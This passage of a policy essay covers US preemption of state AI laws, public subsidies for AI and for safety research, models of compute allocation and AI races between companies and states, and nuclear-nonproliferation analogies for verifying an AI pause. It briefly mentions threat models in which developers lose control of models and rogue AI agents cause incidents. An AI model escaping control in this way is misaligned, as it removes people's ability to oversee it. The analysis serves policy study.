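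The Trump administration has tried several ways to override state AI laws without a new statute, and Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes the main ones. An executive order of December 2025 created a task force in the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and withheld some broadband funding from states with "onerous" AI laws. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed statement that federal rules already override some state AI laws. EPIC, a privacy group, argues that neither the president nor the agency has the power to override them.

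Political pressure has worked where legal authority is doubtful. Colorado replaced its broad AI law in May with a weaker one, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department. In Utah, a Republican's bill on frontier AI passed a House committee without opposition but died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable" (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026).

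In June, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan released the first bipartisan draft in Congress, which would preempt state AI laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. A group of 203 state lawmakers also objected, warning that companies would use the preemption in court to strike down state protections.

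On 23 July the two representatives introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. According to Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, it proposes audits and transparency reports for frontier developers. As introduced, the bill would stop states from adding their own requirements for developers on risk transparency, audits and incident reports, which are the main subjects of the New York law.

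Trahan changed course after the Democrats won the midterm elections. Her outline of 19 November would make the federal law a floor, so states could keep stricter rules but not weaker ones. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, report that she also wants disclosure and audits when companies use AI to build new AI with little human involvement, and that Obernolte hasn't agreed to the changes. A floor would preserve New York's 72-hour deadline, but companies would still face much of the variation between state rules that they complain about, and courts would have to decide which of two different rules is stricter.

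By early December, Congress had not passed a law overriding state AI rules. The New York and Illinois laws are due to take effect before the new Congress can vote on an override.

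## Subsidising AI, or only its safety

A government can also pay for AI work it wants more of. Whether this helps depends on what companies would do without the money and which work the money increases.

### The case for public money

By Nordhaus's estimate, innovators keep only about 2% of the value they create, so companies may neglect research that competitors could copy. A government can pay for such work on condition that the researchers publish it.

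Governments also want their own national AI capacity. A country without its own data centres and AI researchers depends on foreign companies for tools that its hospitals and armed forces may come to need, and it has few people who can check those companies' claims.

Some public services attract little private investment, too. The UK government cites an AI system that detects railway faults and a brain atlas that supports more than 40 clinical trials.

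These are good reasons to pay for open research, public computers and particular services. They are weaker reasons to help companies build larger models for sale, because companies already invest heavily in doing so. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft made over $210 billion in capital investments in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). The four companies expect to spend $720–740 billion over the whole year.

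Suppose a government offered to pay 10% of these costs, and the four companies responded by raising their spending from $730 billion to $760 billion. The government would pay $76 billion for $30 billion of extra spending, or about $2.50 for each extra dollar. When a government funds a university project that the team couldn't otherwise afford, it pays about one dollar for each extra dollar.

Money may be getting scarcer even for these companies. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Amazon, Google and Meta together spent $45.2 billion more in the third quarter than their businesses brought in. A year earlier they had $36.4 billion left over. A subsidy would make more difference if investors stopped paying for data centres, but taxpayers would then be financing projects that shareholders had turned down.

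### What governments pay for and what they give up

The largest programmes support chip-making. In 2022 the US Congress set aside $39 billion to help companies build domestic chip factories, and added a tax credit that it later raised from 25% to 35% of the cost. The aim was to depend less on Taiwan, and the factories also make chips for cars and phones, so only part of this support is a subsidy for AI.

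Data centres also get less visible support, as most American states let them buy servers and other equipment without paying sales tax. Bloomberg Government reports that this exemption cost Virginia $1.6 billion in the 2025 fiscal year, about 16 times the annual cost the state first projected. Texas expected to lose $130 million but lost over $1 billion. Georgia has raised its estimate for 2026 to $2.5 billion, according to AutoInformed. The forecasts were too low because the cost of an exemption rises with how much companies buy. At a sales tax of 6%, Virginia's $1.6 billion corresponds to about $27 billion of equipment. The national cost is unknown because at least 14 states don't disclose theirs, Fortune (2026) reports.

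At least part of this tax relief is a subsidy. The National Taxpayers Union (2026), which campaigns for lower taxes, disagrees. It argues that states almost always exempt business equipment, because taxing both a mill's machines and the paper it sells would tax the same product twice. That is a fair point about sales taxes in general, but Virginia limits this exemption to data centres that meet minimum levels of investment and employment, so a dentist there still pays tax on her computer.

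*Backlash Spurs Review of Data Center Tax Breaks* (Moore, 2026) reports that more than a dozen states are cutting back or rewriting these exemptions. Opponents point to signs that companies would build many of the data centres anyway, but Virginia's legislative auditors estimated in 2019 that 90% of the investment would have gone elsewhere without the exemption. Both can be right, because a tax break can move a data centre from Ohio to Virginia without adding one to the country. So each state has a reason to keep its exemption as long as its neighbours do.

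Public compute and research get much less money in the United States. Congress recently provided $30 million for the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers and students access to computers and data. ARI, an advocacy group for responsible AI, welcomed the money. Virginia's data-centre exemption costs over 50 times as much. The White House also wants to cut the budget of the National Science Foundation, which pays for much university research, from $8.75 billion to about $4 billion, according to ASME's *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts*. Congress rejected a similar cut the year before.

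Britain plans to spend more on research than on chips. Its public research funder has committed £1.6 billion to AI over four years. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* describes a separate £2 billion plan that includes a twentyfold expansion of public compute and up to £500 million for a unit that works with British AI companies.

### What governments spend on safety

Spending on AI safety is tiny by comparison. CAISI, the American office that tests AI models, received $10 million in the last budget, according to ARI (2026). NIST (2026), the standards agency that runs CAISI, puts the office's budget at $11 million and has requested $28 million for 2027. The increase is partly meant to speed up the adoption of American AI, so not all of it would go to safety. IFP, a think tank, estimates that CAISI needs at least $84 million a year for the AI-readiness work the government has given it,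 which is about as much as the four big technology companies invest every hour.

Britain's AI Security Institute has £66 million for 2025/26 and then £60 million a year, according to DSIT, the ministry that runs it. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that in October 2026 the government promised the institute another £120 million, as well as £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats. A further £40 million will pay for a unit to investigate incidents involving rogue AI agents (Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026)).

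AI companies including OpenAI and Anthropic will add £200 million in credits for their models, according to TechRadar's *The UK government wants to invest £100 million*. Credits usually cost a company less to provide than their stated value. These credits also make the biosecurity laboratory depend on companies whose models another part of the government has to test.

These sums leave out safety research at universities and defence agencies, so total public spending is higher. It would have to be far higher to approach 1% of what the four companies invest.

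### Speeding up protection instead of AI in general

Nick Bostrom proposed differential technology development in 2002. A government that follows it funds vaccines, software security or methods for controlling AI, and tries to delay dangerous technologies until protections against them are ready.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* offers a reason to think that faster science in general might be enough. Imagine that governments and large companies defend people with the newest technology, while terrorists can use only what is T years old. If capabilities grow at a rate g each year and are equally useful for defence and attack, then

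defence / attack = (1 + g)^T.

With a ten-year lag, this ratio is 1.22 at 2% growth and 1.48 at 4%, so faster growth helps the defenders. But AI may let small groups catch up. If it gives them a fraction x of the capabilities they would otherwise lack, the ratio becomes

defence / attack = 1 / [(1 − x) / (1 + g)^T + x].

When x is one half, doubling growth from 2% to 4% raises the ratio only from 1.10 to 1.19. When x is 1, the ratio doesn't change. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) finds that faster science still helps as long as x is below 1, but the result covers only attackers who lag behind. It doesn't apply if a developer loses control of its own newest model, because nobody then has a head start.

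Funders may struggle to find safety work that can't also be used to cause harm. In October 2026, governments and companies took websites offline after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind much of the web. A tool that finds such flaws can help defenders fix them, but it can also help criminals exploit any that aren't fixed in time.

Safety research can advance capability in the same way. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, some of them motivated by safety, showed how to train an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. The method made language models better at following instructions, which helped turn them into products such as ChatGPT.

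*X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) proposes judging research by how much it improves safety relative to capability. Suppose one technique cuts harmful answers by 30% and makes the model much better at everything else, while another cuts them by 15% and has no other effect. A company has a commercial reason to develop the first technique, so public money probably adds more if it goes to the second.

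Researchers also have a reason to describe ordinary capability work as safety work when they apply for grants, as *Safetywashing* (2024) warns. The paper recommends that every new safety test be published with a figure for how closely its scores follow general capability. If better models nearly always do better on a test, companies will raise the scores anyway by building better models. This figure is a useful filter, but it describes existing models, so it can't prove that a new technique won't help someone build a stronger one.

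Even purely protective research may achieve little if nobody acts on it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that much safety research helps only if people can restrain development. For instance, a test that reveals a dangerous ability prevents harm only if the developer holds the model back. Racing also leaves researchers less time to study each model before the next one arrives. AI that automates research could worsen this by speeding up capability more than safeguards (*Measuring AI R&D Automation*, 2026). A safety subsidy is therefore more useful alongside a rule that can stop a release.

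### Grants, prizes, purchases and institutes

A funder can pay for effort or for results. To pay for results, it has to be able to describe them beforehand.

| Way of paying | What the funder must specify | Who bears the cost of failure | A possible use in AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grant | A field and a way to choose researchers | The funder | Find out why models deceive their users |
| Prize | A result and a test for it | The researchers | Build a monitor that catches 95% of planted attacks |
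| Purchase commitment | A product, a price and a quantity | The producer | Supply chips that resist tampering |
| Public institute | A mission and a budget | The funder | Test each new frontier model |

Grants require the least knowledge from governments. Britain's AI Security Institute launched a £5 million fund with grants of up to £200,000 per project, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. The fund can pay for at least 25 projects, including some that will find nothing.

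A government that offers a prize pays nothing until someone succeeds, but each team must finance its own attempt. If an attempt costs $2 million and has a one in ten chance of winning, the prize has to exceed $20 million to be worth the risk. Small university groups usually can't take that risk.

People can also disagree about whether an invention has passed the test. In 1714 the British Parliament offered £20,000 for a way to find a ship's longitude to within half a degree. John Harrison's watch did this on a voyage to Jamaica in 1761–62, but the officials in charge suspected that it had succeeded by luck, and he received the last of his money only in 1773. Agreeing on a test for a safe human-level AI would be even harder, which is partly why McGinnis preferred grants.

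Purchase commitments suit products that companies already roughly know how to make, because funders have to describe in the contract what they will buy. In 2009 five governments and the Gates Foundation promised $1.5 billion towards pneumococcal vaccines for poor countries. Vaccines of this kind already existed, so the funders could specify which strains a new one had to cover and what it could cost.

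An institute can change its work when AI models change. It can also keep its staff between projects, if it pays enough to stop AI companies from hiring them. Grants and institutes therefore look best for the unsolved problem of controlling human-level AI, while prizes and purchases could work for narrower tools.

### Who should give up compute for safety research

Safety researchers need compute as well as money, and companies want to use the same chips for other things. Gan models how a company should divide its compute between capability research (x), safety research (s) and customers (i):

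x + s + i = 1

In the reference case, 50% goes to capability research, 5% to safety and 45% to customers. The company again takes 18 months to reach AI that outperforms top experts, with a 75% chance that people permanently lose control along the way.

A regulator wants more safety research, but it won't let customers lose more than 11.5% of the value they would have received in those 18 months. It can take the compute from either of the other two uses:

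- *From customers.* They get less service now, but nothing arrives later.
- *From capability research.* Stronger models arrive later, so safety researchers have more time to prepare for each one. People also spend longer with each dangerous model. On balance this removes 25% more danger for the same amount of compute, but it delays the day when capability research ends and its chips become free.

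The better source of safety compute depends on how many of those freed chips customers can use. If they can use them all, their share jumps from 45% to 95% when capability research ends. They then lose a lot from delay, so they should supply that compute. If they can't use any, they lose little from delay, and capability research should supply some of the safety compute. Gan puts the break-even point, or *funding threshold*, at a customer share of 63.5% after capability research ends.

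| Division of compute | Chance of catastrophe in the model |
|---|---|
| 5% for safety throughout | 75% |
| 14.8% for safety throughout, with the extra taken from customers | 58% |
| The same loss to customers, with most of the safety work done early | 51% |

In the middle case, customers keep 35.23% of the compute. They give up their least valuable uses first, so they lose 1 − √(35.23/45) = 11.5% of the value. The last allocation puts more than a third of all compute into safety at the start and returns to 5% about halfway to the final model. Early safety work is worth more because it protects people from every later model, and customers lose less by giving up compute early because the early models are less useful.

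These percentages depend on the scenario's assumptions and are not estimates of the real danger or of what safety research can achieve. If the initial chance of catastrophe is 25% instead of the AI Futures Project's 75%, the same approach lowers it to 14%. Gan set the productivity of safety research so that a year's pause at the beginning would reduce the 75% to 40%, which assumes that the research works well. The model also assumes that the danger ends once AI outperforms the top experts. In a variant where the danger continues, a fixed allocation with the same limit on customers' losses leaves a 99% chance of catastrophe.

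The advice on who should give up compute is also sensitive to how a company divides it. If capability research takes more than 64% of a company's compute, slowing that research is the cheaper way to supply the extra compute, however many of the freed chips customers can use. Anthropic's accounts, which Gan cites, show that at most 27% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to serving paying customers. The rest, at least 73%, went to research, internal use and free users, which suggests that capability research should supply the extra compute at Anthropic. But the accounts don't separate free users from research, so the research share could be below 64%.

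Gan's model has no prices, but the same accounts give a rough idea of what a subsidy would cost. Anthropic spent $5.56 billion on compute and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026. At that rate, moving an extra 9.8% of one such company's compute to safety would cost about $2.2 billion a year, or 200 times CAISI's budget. A government could require the shift instead of paying for it, but either way it would have to tell safety research from capability research. That distinction has a large effect on risk in the model. Among the fixed allocations that Gan tested, not knowing how productive safety research is adds at most 0.15 percentage points of risk, but if safety work might also advance capability, the increase can be 5.9 points or more.

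### Whether a tax on chips should pay for it

Jones estimated that a 1% risk could justify spending about 5% of GDP a year on safety. One of his ideas for raising the money is a tax on GPUs, the chips that train and run most AI models. The tax would apply to all AI companies, which he sees as caught in a prisoner's dilemma in which each expects the race to go on even if it slows down itself (Stanford GSB, 2026).

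If half of the four companies' investment went on such chips, a 1% tax would raise about $3.65 billion a year. That would pay for Gan's shift of compute at one large company and leave over $1 billion for other research. In most of the cases Jones models, spending at least 1% of GDP a year can be justified, which for the United States is about $300 billion. Raising that much would take a tax of about 82%, even if companies kept buying as many chips as before.

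The economist Brian Albrecht opposes any tax on compute because it discourages useful production. Bayesian Investor (2026), a blog that supports such a tax, accepts that it would be inefficient in normal times but defends it as a last resort if governments can raise little more from other taxes. Current spending on AI safety is small enough that any government could fund it from other taxes. A chip tax makes more sense if the government also wants companies to buy fewer chips, although it would apply equally to chips used for cancer research.

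States could start by ending the exemptions for data centres. In northern Virginia, this would work like a 6% tax on chips, and it wouldn't need a new tax law from Congress.

### The nanotechnology precedent

The United States has subsidised one of the technologies that Joy wanted scientists to give up. President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative in January 2000, three months before Joy's essay appeared. The initiative spent $464 million in its first full year and has since spent more than $40 billion.

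Little of this went to safety at first. In 2006 the agencies involved reported spending $37.7 million on risks to health and the environment, under 3% of the total. Congress's auditors checked the projects two years later and found that about 18% of that money had gone to research that wasn't mainly about those risks. Safety's share of the total later rose to about 5%.

Regulation came later still. In 2008 the EPA asked companies to report voluntarily on the nanomaterials they made, and it estimated that their reports left out about 90% of those on the market. The EPA had restricted some new nanomaterials one by one, but it didn't require companies to report on existing ones until 2017, seventeen years after Clinton's announcement.

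No disaster followed, but researchers did find specific dangers. In 2008, for example, they found evidence that long carbon nanotubes can harm mice in the same way as asbestos, and in 2013 a federal agency recommended a strict limit on workers' exposure. The small safety budget helped pay for such work. Nanotechnology contributed to useful products, such as the fat particles that carry mRNA vaccines into cells, though nobody knows how many of these products would have appeared without the subsidy.

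The good outcome owes a lot to what the scientists worked on. Joy feared machines that could copy themselves, but the programme mostly funded new materials, electronics and medicines, so it could expand for years without approaching the danger that worried him most. The companies building human-level AI, by contrast, are working directly towards what worries their critics. Private investors pay for most of that work, so a government can't steer it by choosing which grants to award.

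## Rival states and the comparison with nuclear technology

A government can ban, tax or subsidise AI at home, but it can't decide for other governments. If it slows its own developers and a rival state carries on, the same dangers may arise anyway and the rival may take the lead. Researchers model this problem as a race in which everyone would be safer if all competitors slowed down, but each fears slowing down alone.

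### A race between two teams

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the precipice*, set out a simple model of such a race:

1. Chance gives each team a capability, c, somewhere between 0 and μ.
2. Each team chooses its level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. The team with the highest c − s builds the first powerful AI.
4. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

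A working AI is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster leaves everyone with 0. A rival's success is worth 1 − e to a team, where e is the *enmity* between the teams. When e = 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams with e = 1 and μ = 1, and suppose that neither knows its own capability or the other's. If one team lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01, and winning is worth s. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases it now runs an extra 0.01 risk of disaster. It stops cutting corners when

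0.01 × s = 0.01 × ½, so s = ½.

The race therefore has a 50% chance of ending in disaster. If both teams had taken full precautions, each would still have had a 50% chance of winning, with no risk of disaster.

Now suppose both teams know their own and each other's capabilities. The stronger team wins, but it takes only as many precautions as its lead allows. With a lead of 0.3, it chooses a safety level of 0.3, because the weaker team could then catch up only by dropping all precautions, which would make disaster certain. A lead of 0.1 leaves a 90% risk, so close races are the most dangerous. The average lead between two such teams is one third, which makes the average risk 67%.

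The formulas give these chances of disaster for other cases:

| Case | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams instead of two | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Half the enmity (e = 0.5) | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Capability matters twice as much (μ = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Extra teams make the race more dangerous in these cases, and less enmity makes it safer. Ignorance is always safest, which would conflict with a government's desire for inspections.

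*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022) argues that that result depends on extreme assumptions. In the original model, the slightest lead guarantees victory, and only the winner's precautions matter. If luck also affects who wins, teams that learn they are far apart compete less, and public knowledge often lowers the risk. The race for the atomic bomb also shows that ignorance of a rival's progress can be dangerous. Some American physicists feared that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere, and some still worried after their calculations made this look improbable. The government pressed on partly because it didn't know how far Germany had got.

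### Why rivals may race even when nobody gains

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) explains why a company might join a race that it expects to leave it worse off. Suppose, with invented numbers, that human-level AI is worth 100 to the company that builds it, but has a 20% chance of causing a disaster in which every company would lose 1,000. Even the winner expects to lose 120 (0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 1,000). But if a rival is building it anyway, a company that stays out expects to lose 200. It does better by joining, which gives it an even chance of winning and cuts its expected loss to 160.

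In their model, dividing the industry's resources among more companies increases the risk, because each company puts a larger share into speed. Limiting resources doesn't always help, since companies with more resources may also put more into safety. UChicago Harris (2026) adds that if one company can convincingly commit to going slower, its competitors should slow down too. That contradicts the common fear that restraint only helps rivals, but the model is about companies. Governments can reduce the number of competing companies by allowing mergers, which isn't an option for rival states such as the United States and China.

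Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, allow two developers to change speed as they watch each other. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed pace, and a shared disaster becomes possible once the best AI gets ahead of it. Suppose that racing at full speed raises a developer's profits by 20% a year, that a rival's racing lowers them by 10%, and that safety advances at half of full speed. The outcome then depends on the risk from racing:

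- *Below 5% a year.* Both race, because racing together adds ½ × (20% − 10%) = 5% a year to their profits compared with keeping pace with safety together.
- *Between 5% and 10%.* Both racing and mutual restraint can last, depending on what each expects of the other.
- *Above 10%.* Permanent racing breaks down. Slowing down alone costs a developer ½ × 20% = 10% a year, which is less than the risk it avoids.

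If safety advances at 80% of full speed instead, the two limits fall to 2% and 4%, so faster safety research makes restraint easier to sustain. Restraint also has to start early enough, because the leader keeps racing if safety is already far behind.

Secrecy makes restraint harder in this model because, in the middle range, restraint lasts only if each side discovers the other's progress soon enough to respond. Armstrong and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about information because the teams in their model choose once and can't react to what they learn later. Governments can react, so the newer model probably describes them better.

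Trust matters as well as information. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a race in which stopping is permanent and each side suspects that the other may never stop. If trust is low, both race until disaster strikes. Faster detection can do harm at first, because each side prefers to wait until it has seen the other stop. Fudenberg and Koh think both of their models may also apply to the United States and China.

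### Whether restraint helps hostile states

American politicians and companies often cite China as a reason to avoid regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) quotes Senator Ted Cruz, who wanted to beat China through innovation instead of "European-style regulations". Amodei made a version of the argument to Congress in 2023. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, who in 2024 called the hope of a safety treaty "fanciful".

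The most careful version of this argument is that if advanced AI brings a decisive military advantage, and the rival won't stop and takes fewer precautions, then a country that holds back makes a catastrophe more likely and loses its influence over the result.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) tests this in a scenario where the rival is six months behind and gains safety knowledge half as fast. If both countries race, the chance of catastrophe is 80%.

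| What the leading country does alone | Chance of catastrophe anywhere |
|---|---|
| Races | 80% |
| Pauses for a year at the start and does safety research | 29% |
| Keeps 5% of compute for capability research and 25% for safety | 41% |
| Keeps its own monthly risk below a ceiling | 97% |

The risk ceiling backfires because it slows the leader late in the race, when a rival with an equally dangerous system can catch up. So the argument about hostile states counts strongly against some kinds of restraint but hardly at all against an early pause. However, these figures assume that all danger ends when the first country finishes. If each country's AI instead remains dangerous until its own programme is complete, delaying the race achieves little, and even a two-year pause by both countries leaves a 79% chance of catastrophe, rather than 7%.

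Abiri rejects the argument for winning first and making rules afterwards, a policy he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice". The argument holds only if a lead lasts, rules seriously slow innovation, and dropping them makes a country more secure. He thinks all three conditions are false. AI capabilities spread within months, so a country gives up lasting safety for a brief advantage. He also thinks China behaves in much the same way. In 2023, for example, it dropped a plan to license all generative AI services in advance. Each country then points to the other's weak rules to justify its own.

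A short lead can also support the opposite conclusion. If the United States is only six months ahead, a rule that delays it by seven months could end its lead. Abiri's reply works if being first for a few months brings little lasting benefit, but it is weaker if AI can speed up AI research, because a small lead might then grow quickly. However, many rules would cause hardly any delay, such as requiring developers to seal their test environments or report an intrusion within 72 hours.

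### The gap between the United States and China

Abiri reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. The figures come from Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025* and describe a leaderboard on which people vote for the better of two answers. Voters may not notice differences that matter in long research tasks. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14. The AI Futures Project estimates the American lead at four to eight months.

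The gap remained in September 2026. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 on the index kept by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, while Xiaomi said its MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 46.3, the best result among the open-weight models Xiaomi compared. Those points don't convert directly into months, and China may have stronger models that it hasn't released.

The United States has tried to preserve its lead by restricting chip exports. In October 2022 it banned sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. Nvidia designed weaker versions that complied with the rules, and the government banned those a year later. In 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales of another weakened chip, the H20, then allowed them in return for 15% of the revenue. In December it announced that it would also allow sales of the much stronger H200, in return for 25%. HotHardware reported that Nvidia still assumed no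 revenue from Chinese data centres in its August 2026 sales forecast.

The controls seem to have made compute scarcer in China without preventing companies there from building capable models. The founder of DeepSeek said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on chips, not money. DeepSeek still trained the base model for R1 on about 2,000 of Nvidia's weaker chips. An American official told Congress in 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, far fewer than Nvidia sells. But smugglers have brought in many more. Nobody can observe what Chinese companies would have built without the controls.

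Export controls also have drawbacks, because they encourage China to build its own chip industry and to retaliate. The United States tightened its rules in December 2024, and one day later China banned exports to the United States of gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics.

Protecting knowledge may delay a rival longer than restricting its chips. In Gan's scenario, the rival needs a year to catch up with a leader that has stopped. Halving the growth of the rival's research capacity, a rough stand-in for chip controls, adds 1.3 months to that year, while halving the speed at which the leader's knowledge reaches the rival adds 2.9 months. But Gan doesn't compare the costs of the two policies, and a company can't keep a method secret if its researchers have already published it.

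### How governments prohibited, regulated and subsidised nuclear technology

Governments faced a comparable decision about nuclear technology after 1945, and they began with a plan for international ownership. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, proposed to the United Nations that an international authority should control every dangerous stage of nuclear work, starting with uranium mines. The United States, the only country with atomic bombs, would give them up once the system was working, and no country would be able to veto the punishment of a violator.

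The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first, but neither side was willing to make the first move. The Soviet Union also objected to losing its veto. A UN commission approved the plan that December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not pass the Security Council because the Soviet Union had a veto there. Helped by spies in the American programme, the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949, so secrecy had preserved the American lead for only four years.

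President Eisenhower turned to subsidies in December 1953 with the Atoms for Peace programme. The United States trained foreign scientists and supplied research reactors and uranium in return for promises of peaceful use. The same skills and materials could also help a country make weapons. India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, using heavy water from the United States. A government that gives other countries AI chips or models in the hope of influencing them takes a similar risk.

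Regulation followed. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, promotes civilian nuclear power and inspects it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, combined all three options in one bargain:

- *A partial ban.* Countries without nuclear weapons promised never to get them. The five that had tested one before 1967 could keep theirs, but promised to negotiate disarmament in good faith.
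- *Regulation.* Countries without the weapons had to let the IAEA inspect their nuclear material.
- *Subsidy.* In return, they could expect help with civilian nuclear technology.

*Who's Driving?* (2025) argues that nuclear cooperation only limits harm, whereas cooperation on AI can also create gains. This overstates the difference, because access to reactors was part of the nuclear bargain. But AI could offer poorer countries much more than reactors did.

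President Kennedy warned in March 1963 that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975. There are nine today: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel, which has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the weapons they inherited from the Soviet Union.

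The treaty is only part of the reason so few states have nuclear weapons. Germany and Japan relied on American protection, and American pressure helped to end secret programmes in South Korea and Taiwan. The two superpowers also shared an interest in keeping the bomb from everyone else, even while they built thousands of their own. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) considers whether human-level AI would change the nuclear balance or mainly put destructive power into more hands. If it mainly put that power into more hands, the United States and China would have a similar shared interest in keeping it from others.

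Several members broke the treaty. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme that inspectors discovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. Libya bought centrifuge designs on the black market and gave up its programme in 2003. North Korea announced its withdrawal the same year and tested a bomb in 2006. Iran hid an enrichment plant until an opposition group revealed it in 2002. The IAEA's board again found Iran in breach of its obligations in June 2025, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites that month. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined.

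McGinnis took Iran and North Korea as evidence that nobody can enforce a ban. Yet only nine states have nuclear weapons, which suggests that even imperfect inspections, backed by alliances and threats, can slow the spread of a weapon considerably. Whether slowing the spread would be enough for AI depends on the danger, because the world has lived with North Korea's bombs since 2006 but might not survive even one AI that nobody could control.

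### What inspectors could check

AI leaves fewer traces than nuclear technology, where inspectors look for a scarce physical material. The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, as roughly enough for one bomb. Its inspectors weigh material, seal containers, install cameras and wipe surfaces to collect tiny particles that reveal how far uranium has been enriched.

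| What inspectors look for | Can they count it? | How easily can a country hide it? | Does finding it reveal its purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium and enriched uranium | Yes, by weight and radiation | With difficulty, because making it takes large plants | Largely, since power stations rarely need highly enriched uranium |
| AI chips | Yes, from factory records and visits | Easily in small numbers | No, the same chip can serve customers or train a model |
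| Data centres | Yes, if they are large | With difficulty if large, easily if small | No, unless inspectors can see what runs there |
| Software and model weights | No, because anyone can copy them | Very easily | Only if inspectors can examine or run the model |

Chips are the best starting point because so few companies make them. But an agreement would have to account for the millions already sold, and inspectors would still need to know what the declared chips were doing. In 2023, Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips save occasional copies of a model's weights during training, so that inspectors could later repeat small parts of the training to check the developer's records. This could expose false records, but it wouldn't find undeclared chips.

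Inspections can also reveal too much. Gan cites Coe and Vaynman (2020), who argue that arms control is rare because the openness needed to prove compliance can threaten a country's security. An inspector who can tell what a model is learning may also learn how to build it. The United States and the Soviet Union partly solved this problem in 1987, when they agreed to abolish medium-range missiles. American inspectors stayed at the gates of a Soviet missile factory and measured what came out, without touring the production lines. Inspectors who measured a data centre's electricity use from outside would also see few secrets, but they would learn much less about the product.

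### Why an agreement on AI could wear out

A country that joins an agreement needs time to respond if the other side cheats. The AI Futures Project's Plan A describes a hypothetical American-Chinese pause from 2035 to 2040, with declared chips and audited data centres. Gan asks how long such a pause could last if each country takes part only while it benefits.

In his example, a country gets 2.5 from keeping the agreement, 3.2 from cheating successfully and 1.0 from an open race, which is also what it gets if inspectors catch it in time. If p is the chance of being caught, cheating doesn't pay when

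(1 − p) × 3.2 + p × 1.0 < 2.5, so p > 32%.

Inspectors have to catch the cheating country before it overtakes the one that is still pausing. This gets harder every month because, although the pause stops research on stronger models, both countries keep adding chips and their compute doubles every six months. A secret project that starts later therefore catches up faster, even though the visible gap between the two countries hasn't changed.

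| Month of the pause | Months a cheat needs to catch up | Cost to each country of enough monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 |

Each country gains 1.5 from the agreement (2.5 − 1.0), so it won't pay more than that for monitoring. The cost passes 1.5 shortly before month 19, so the agreement stops being worthwhile long before five years are up.

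The agreement would last until about month 32 if monitoring cost half as much, but it couldn't start if monitoring cost twice as much. Verified safety research by both countries would extend it to between 25 and 26 months. Closer rivals have less time for an agreement. A country six months behind the leader but with as much compute could catch up in 4.4 months, and an agreement with it would never be worth the normal monitoring cost.

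The payoffs are invented, and Gan says that no evidence guides some of them. A 32% chance of detection makes cheating unattractive, but a country that cheats anyway still succeeds about two times in three. The threat to restart also has to be believable. When Gan uses the scenario's own 80% risk from racing, the honest country would at first rather keep waiting than join the race, so its threat doesn't deter cheating. In that case, cooperation works only between about month 6 and month 10, after safety research has made a race less deadly.

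The general point doesn't depend on those numbers, and diplomats have faced this problem before. The Iran nuclear agreement of 2015 limited centrifuges and uranium stocks so that Iran would need about a year to make enough material for a bomb. The United States left the agreement in 2018, Iran expanded its enrichment, and by July 2024 the American Secretary of State put the time at one or two weeks. An AI agreement could similarly limit the number of chips as well as what people do with them. In Gan's model, this would stop the time to catch up from shrinking, but it would also deny customers the extra compute that new chips would otherwise provide during the pause.

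### Talks between the United States and China, and at the UN

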